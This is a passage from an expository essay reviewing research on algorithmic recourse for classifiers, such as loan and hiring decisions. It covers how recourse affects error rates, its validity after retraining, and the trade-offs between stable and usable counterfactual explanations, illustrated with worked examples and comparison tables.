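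The main theorem assumes a classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible, with people on its boundary equally likely to repay or default. Recourse then raises the error rate whether applicants are compliant or defiant, as long as some refused people take it up. Take an applicant with a 10% chance of repaying. Refusing her is a mistake 10% of the time. If she uses recourse to reach the boundary, the lender approves her, which is a mistake 50% of the time if she is compliant and 90% if she is defiant. The paper extends the result to classifiers that are good but not optimal.

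In one example, the people who would repay and those who would default form equally large groups with normally distributed features. Without recourse, the best classifier misclassifies 12% of people. If every refused person takes up recourse, the error rate rises to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case.

The error rate is a questionable measure of harm in the compliant case. The paper's formulas imply that 44% of the population originally get a loan and repay it, while 6% get one and default. With recourse, 69% repay and 31% default. If a repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs it, its profit does not change. The error rate rises by 19 percentage points, and so does the share of people who would repay. Whether the change is harmful depends on how much a default hurts a borrower and how much a repaid loan helps one. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven suggest giving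 users and lenders different loss functions in future work. The harm is clearer in the defiant case, because half of the population default and the lender's profit falls to zero.

They also ran simulations on three real datasets, using three ways to find counterfactuals. They assumed people were compliant, and trained a separate model to estimate people's chance of the good outcome after changing their features. On a census dataset about income, the average error rate rose in 28 of 30 combinations of classifier and counterfactual method. With logistic regression and Wachter's method it rose from 21% to 30%, but with gradient-boosted trees and the same method it fell from 15% to 5%. The results for the Give Me Some Credit dataset were too uncertain to show whether the error rate rose or fell.

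A lender that expects people to use recourse can tighten its rule in advance. If it wants to lend to people above a certain line, and refused people can move a distance D towards that line, it can raise the line by D. The same people then get loans as would without recourse. In the defiant case, the error rate also stays the same, so the extra work some applicants do achieves nothing. In the compliant case, errors can fall, because some applicants must become more creditworthy before they get the loan. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) acknowledges that this strategy makes loans harder to get.

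Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven conclude that recourse isn't suitable for broad adoption unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. This is a very demanding standard, and their compliant case doesn't establish that applicants are worse off. Their results also don't favour stability over recourse, because a stable method that gets people to the boundary has the same effect on the error rate as an unstable one.

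### Advice that stops working when many people follow it

The main theorem on the risks of recourse assumes that the lender's model stays fixed. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if the organisation retrains its model after people have followed its advice.

The main example is a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software job. A master's degree makes applicants better qualified, whereas activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is an effect of being qualified. Rejected applicants can raise their GitHub activity with tools that generate it automatically. If many do, the retrained model will no longer treat activity as a sign of skill, and may reject the people who followed advice to raise it.

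König and colleagues call a recourse method performatively valid if the best retrained model still accepts everyone whose features the original model would have accepted, whatever the mix of old and new data. They prove that if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, a method can fail to be valid for only two reasons. Either the advice changes effects of qualification, or the decision or the advice depends on such effects.

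The second reason can make even advice to get a degree backfire. In a constructed example, half of the applicants have degrees. All of these graduates have GitHub activity, and 55% of them are qualified. Among applicants without degrees, the 45% who are qualified have GitHub activity and the rest have none. The company rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor activity. If these rejected applicants all get degrees, they will look exactly like the original graduates, but only about 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up 20% of the retraining data, only about 43% of people with these features are qualified. A model with a 50% threshold then rejects everyone with these features, including those who had degrees from the start.

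As a remedy, König and colleagues recommend improvement-focused causal recourse, which looks for the easiest action likely to make the applicant qualified. It changes only causes of qualification, and it remains valid under further assumptions, for example if the unobserved influences on qualification and its effects are drawn again before the person reapplies. They compared it with counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse, which accounts for causal effects but aims only to change the prediction. In a college admissions setting, retraining cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for both of these methods and left it unchanged for improvement-focused recourse.

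We can't infer from that drop how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, and each setting had only one cause and one effect. Improvement-focused recourse also requires causal knowledge that organisations often lack. But the papers by König and by Garreau and their co-authors expose a gap in the argument for putting recourse first. Recourse sensitivity concerns only the model's score, and a person can raise her score without becoming any more likely to repay or do the job.

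Limiting advice to real improvements can also make it more stable. If income affects repayment and savings don't, the income-or-savings lender could tell everyone to raise their income, and similar applicants would no longer get different directions. But an applicant who could reach only the savings threshold would get no advice they could follow.

### Accepting some jumps

If the lender keeps recourse for everyone, the simplest choice is to accept that its advice jumps. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* notes that the closest counterfactual is still a popular definition in research on fairness and on the long-term effects of recourse, so much of this research uses a method that can jump. The jumps happen only at ties, which have measure zero, but they affect everyone close enough to a tie.

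The lender has some control over where the jumps occur. In the earlier example, the lender refuses loans between £10,000 and £20,000. Suppose applicants can change their requests by up to £6,000. The closest counterfactual switches from the smaller loan to the larger one at £15,000, a round number that many people may ask for. But everyone who asks for between £14,000 and £16,000 can reach both loans, so the lender could move the switch to £14,300, where there may be fewer applicants. An applicant for £14,400 would then be told to raise her request by £5,600, which would still get her a loan, although lowering it by £4,400 would have been enough.

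### Using a simpler model

If a model's approved region is convex and people can change their features freely, the closest counterfactual can provide both recourse and stability. Fokkema and colleagues consider the convexity requirement so restrictive that it "seems unworkable", because adding a quadratic feature to the model can create ties for the closest counterfactual.

The loss of accuracy may be smaller than this suggests. On the HELOC credit data, the neural networks that Han and colleagues trained were only one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, so a lender with similar data could use logistic regression and get stable recourse while losing only that point. Some nonlinear rules also allow stable recourse, such as approving applicants in a middle range of some feature and refusing those at both extremes.

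Training can make the model itself robust to small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) found that recourse took more effort and was less likely to work after such training.

### Explaining with other features

The lender can also keep its model and explain it in terms of features derived from the original ones. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with the refused disc, whose score is f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The score isn't linear in x₁ and x₂, but it is linear in their squares. They therefore describe each person by the features

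g(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂², 1),

which have the weights (0, 0, 1, 1, −1) in the score. Their explanation is

(−x₁f(x), −x₂f(x), −f(x), −f(x), 0).

For a refused person, f(x) is negative, so the first two entries point away from the centre and the next two are positive, which means that she should increase the squares. At the centre, the explanation is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). This gives no direction in the original features, but it means that she should increase the norm, her distance from the centre, in whatever way she can. The explanation changes continuously and is never zero for a refused person. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which is about vectors that give a direction in the original features.

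The person now has to turn the advice into an action. At the centre of the disc, this is easy because every direction works if she can move far enough. On the parabola, someone at x = 1 who wants to gain a point and can move by up to 2 has to work out that only moving right increases x² enough.

Derived features can make an explanation stable but useless. Any model is linear in its own score, so a lender could use the score as the derived feature and tell everybody to raise it.

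The approach therefore depends on finding features that people know how to change. In the profile picture example, "increase the contrast" is clear advice even for the picture whose gradient was zero, and the user can choose whether to darken the person or the background. A feature that a neural network has learned would rarely be as easy to act on.

### Listing several options

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people a set containing many or all of the directions that work. Stability then means that the set doesn't change abruptly between very similar people, which they propose measuring with hemi-continuity. Lower hemi-continuity means that options don't suddenly vanish, and upper hemi-continuity means that new options don't suddenly appear far from the existing ones.

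Sets remove the jump at £15,000 when the reach is £6,000, because the letters to applicants on both sides of £15,000 can list both loans.

But the full list of reachable options now changes abruptly at £14,000. Someone who asks for £14,000 can reach £20,000, but someone who asks for £13,999 can't. Lower hemi-continuity fails because nothing on the second applicant's list is close to £20,000. If the lender counted only changes strictly smaller than £6,000, the £20,000 loan would first appear on the lists of applicants asking for just over £14,000, and upper hemi-continuity would fail instead.

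Leaving some options out doesn't solve this. Suppose every refused applicant must get at least one option, every option must be within reach, and the lists must satisfy both halves of hemi-continuity. If one applicant's list includes a loan of £10,000 or less, lower hemi-continuity implies that the lists of all sufficiently similar applicants do too. If her list doesn't, upper hemi-continuity implies that theirs don't either. So among applicants for amounts between £10,000 and £20,000, either every list includes such a loan or none does. But an applicant for £11,000 can reach only the smaller loan, so her list must include it, and an applicant for £19,000 can reach only the larger one, so his list can't include the smaller.

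The impossibility therefore extends to sets. Fokkema and colleagues don't mention this when they suggest that sets make robustness easier to satisfy, but their suggestion is right if the requirement is weakened slightly. The full list of reachable options satisfies upper hemi-continuity when a change of exactly £6,000 counts as reachable. It also ensures that any two refused applicants whose requests are less than £2,000 apart share at least one of the options £10,000 and £20,000. This meets much of the demand for equal treatment, since neither applicant can complain that the lender hid an option she could reach. However, the lender has to estimate what each applicant can reach, and an error could remove an option that she could have used.

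The lender could avoid this by telling everyone the whole rule, "ask for at most £10,000 or at least £20,000", and letting them decide what they can manage. This explanation is the same for everyone, so it is both upper and lower hemi-continuous. It works well for a rule this short, but with many features the approved region may be impossible to describe in a letter, and a lender that fears gaming won't want to disclose it.

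### Lists of nearby and diverse counterfactuals

Leofante and Potyka study lists that contain every counterfactual at most a margin ε further away than the closest one. They prove that if two people, A and B, have the same decision and are less than ε/2 apart, each person's closest counterfactual appears on the other's list. A's closest counterfactual is less than ε/2 further from B than from A, and B's closest counterfactual is less than ε/2 nearer to B than A's is to A. A's closest counterfactual is therefore less than ε further from B than B's own closest one, so it is on B's list.

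With a margin of £1,000, applicants for £14,900 and £15,100 would both see £10,000 and £20,000. But an applicant for £14,499 would see only the smaller loan, because the larger one is more than £1,000 further from the request. Leofante and Potyka recognise that options at the edge of the margin can drop out after an arbitrarily small change. They prove that an option inside the margin by s stays on the list if the person's details change by less than s/2. For the applicant at £14,900, the larger loan is £800 inside the margin, so it stays on the list if her request changes by less than £400.

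These lists can be infinitely long, so the researchers developed a method to choose a few different options. It starts with training examples that got the other decision, keeps the closest ones, and drops any that lie in nearly the same direction as an example it has already chosen. It then searches along the line from the person to each remaining example for the nearest point where the decision changes. In the experiments, the researchers gave each person at most five options to avoid overwhelming them.

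They used small neural networks to compare this method with DiCE, an established way to generate diverse counterfactuals. For each input, they made slightly altered copies and measured how far the list of counterfactuals moved. The table gives average straight-line distances for three of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Distance to the options, new method | Distance to the options, DiCE | Movement of the list, new method | Movement of the list, DiCE |
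|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| no2 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| news | 0.75 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The new method's lists moved less than DiCE's on all three datasets, and it took less than a second per input, while DiCE took more than a minute. But the new method's options were also much closer to the person, which leaves less room for them to move. Relative to that distance, its lists moved about as much as DiCE's on the diabetes data (17% for both), slightly more on no2 (23% against 20%), and clearly less on the news data (28% against 41%). The guarantees for the full lists don't apply to the short ones, and a few people could see large jumps even when the average movement is small.

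Newer work on sets mostly addresses other kinds of robustness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 method that returns a region of counterfactuals that remain valid under small perturbations. It also covers "counterfactual plans", sets of actions with a guaranteed probability of remaining valid when the population changes or the lender retrains its model. A region gives an applicant some room for error, but if it surrounds a single target, it can still change abruptly when the target does.

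A list also leaves the applicant to choose between options. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) proposes a model built from logical clauses that can show why one option leads to a more confident approval than another. This could help her compare a small change that barely secures approval with a larger, safer one. Replacing the list with a single compromise would spare her the choice, but, as with the income-or-savings lender, the combined advice can require a larger change than either option and may fail to get her approved.

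The table compares the choices open to a lender whose current model and explanations can't provide both properties.

| Choice | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep stability and let some advice fail | no jumps | some people who have recourse get no usable direction |
| Use the closest counterfactual and accept jumps | a direction that works for everyone who has recourse | very different advice for similar people near a jump |
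| Use a model with a convex approved region | recourse and stability, if people can change their features freely | a limited choice of models and possibly some accuracy |
| Explain with derived features | stable advice, if the score is linear in features that vary continuously | people must work out how to change those features |
| List every option within reach | every option works | abrupt changes when an option comes within reach, and possibly a very long list |
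| List every option within a margin of the closest | similar people see each other's closest option | options at the edge of the margin can vanish, and the list may be infinite |
| List a few diverse options | a short list of options that change the decision | no guarantee against jumps |
| Publish the whole approval rule | the same information for everyone | people must judge what they can reach, and the lender discloses its rule |
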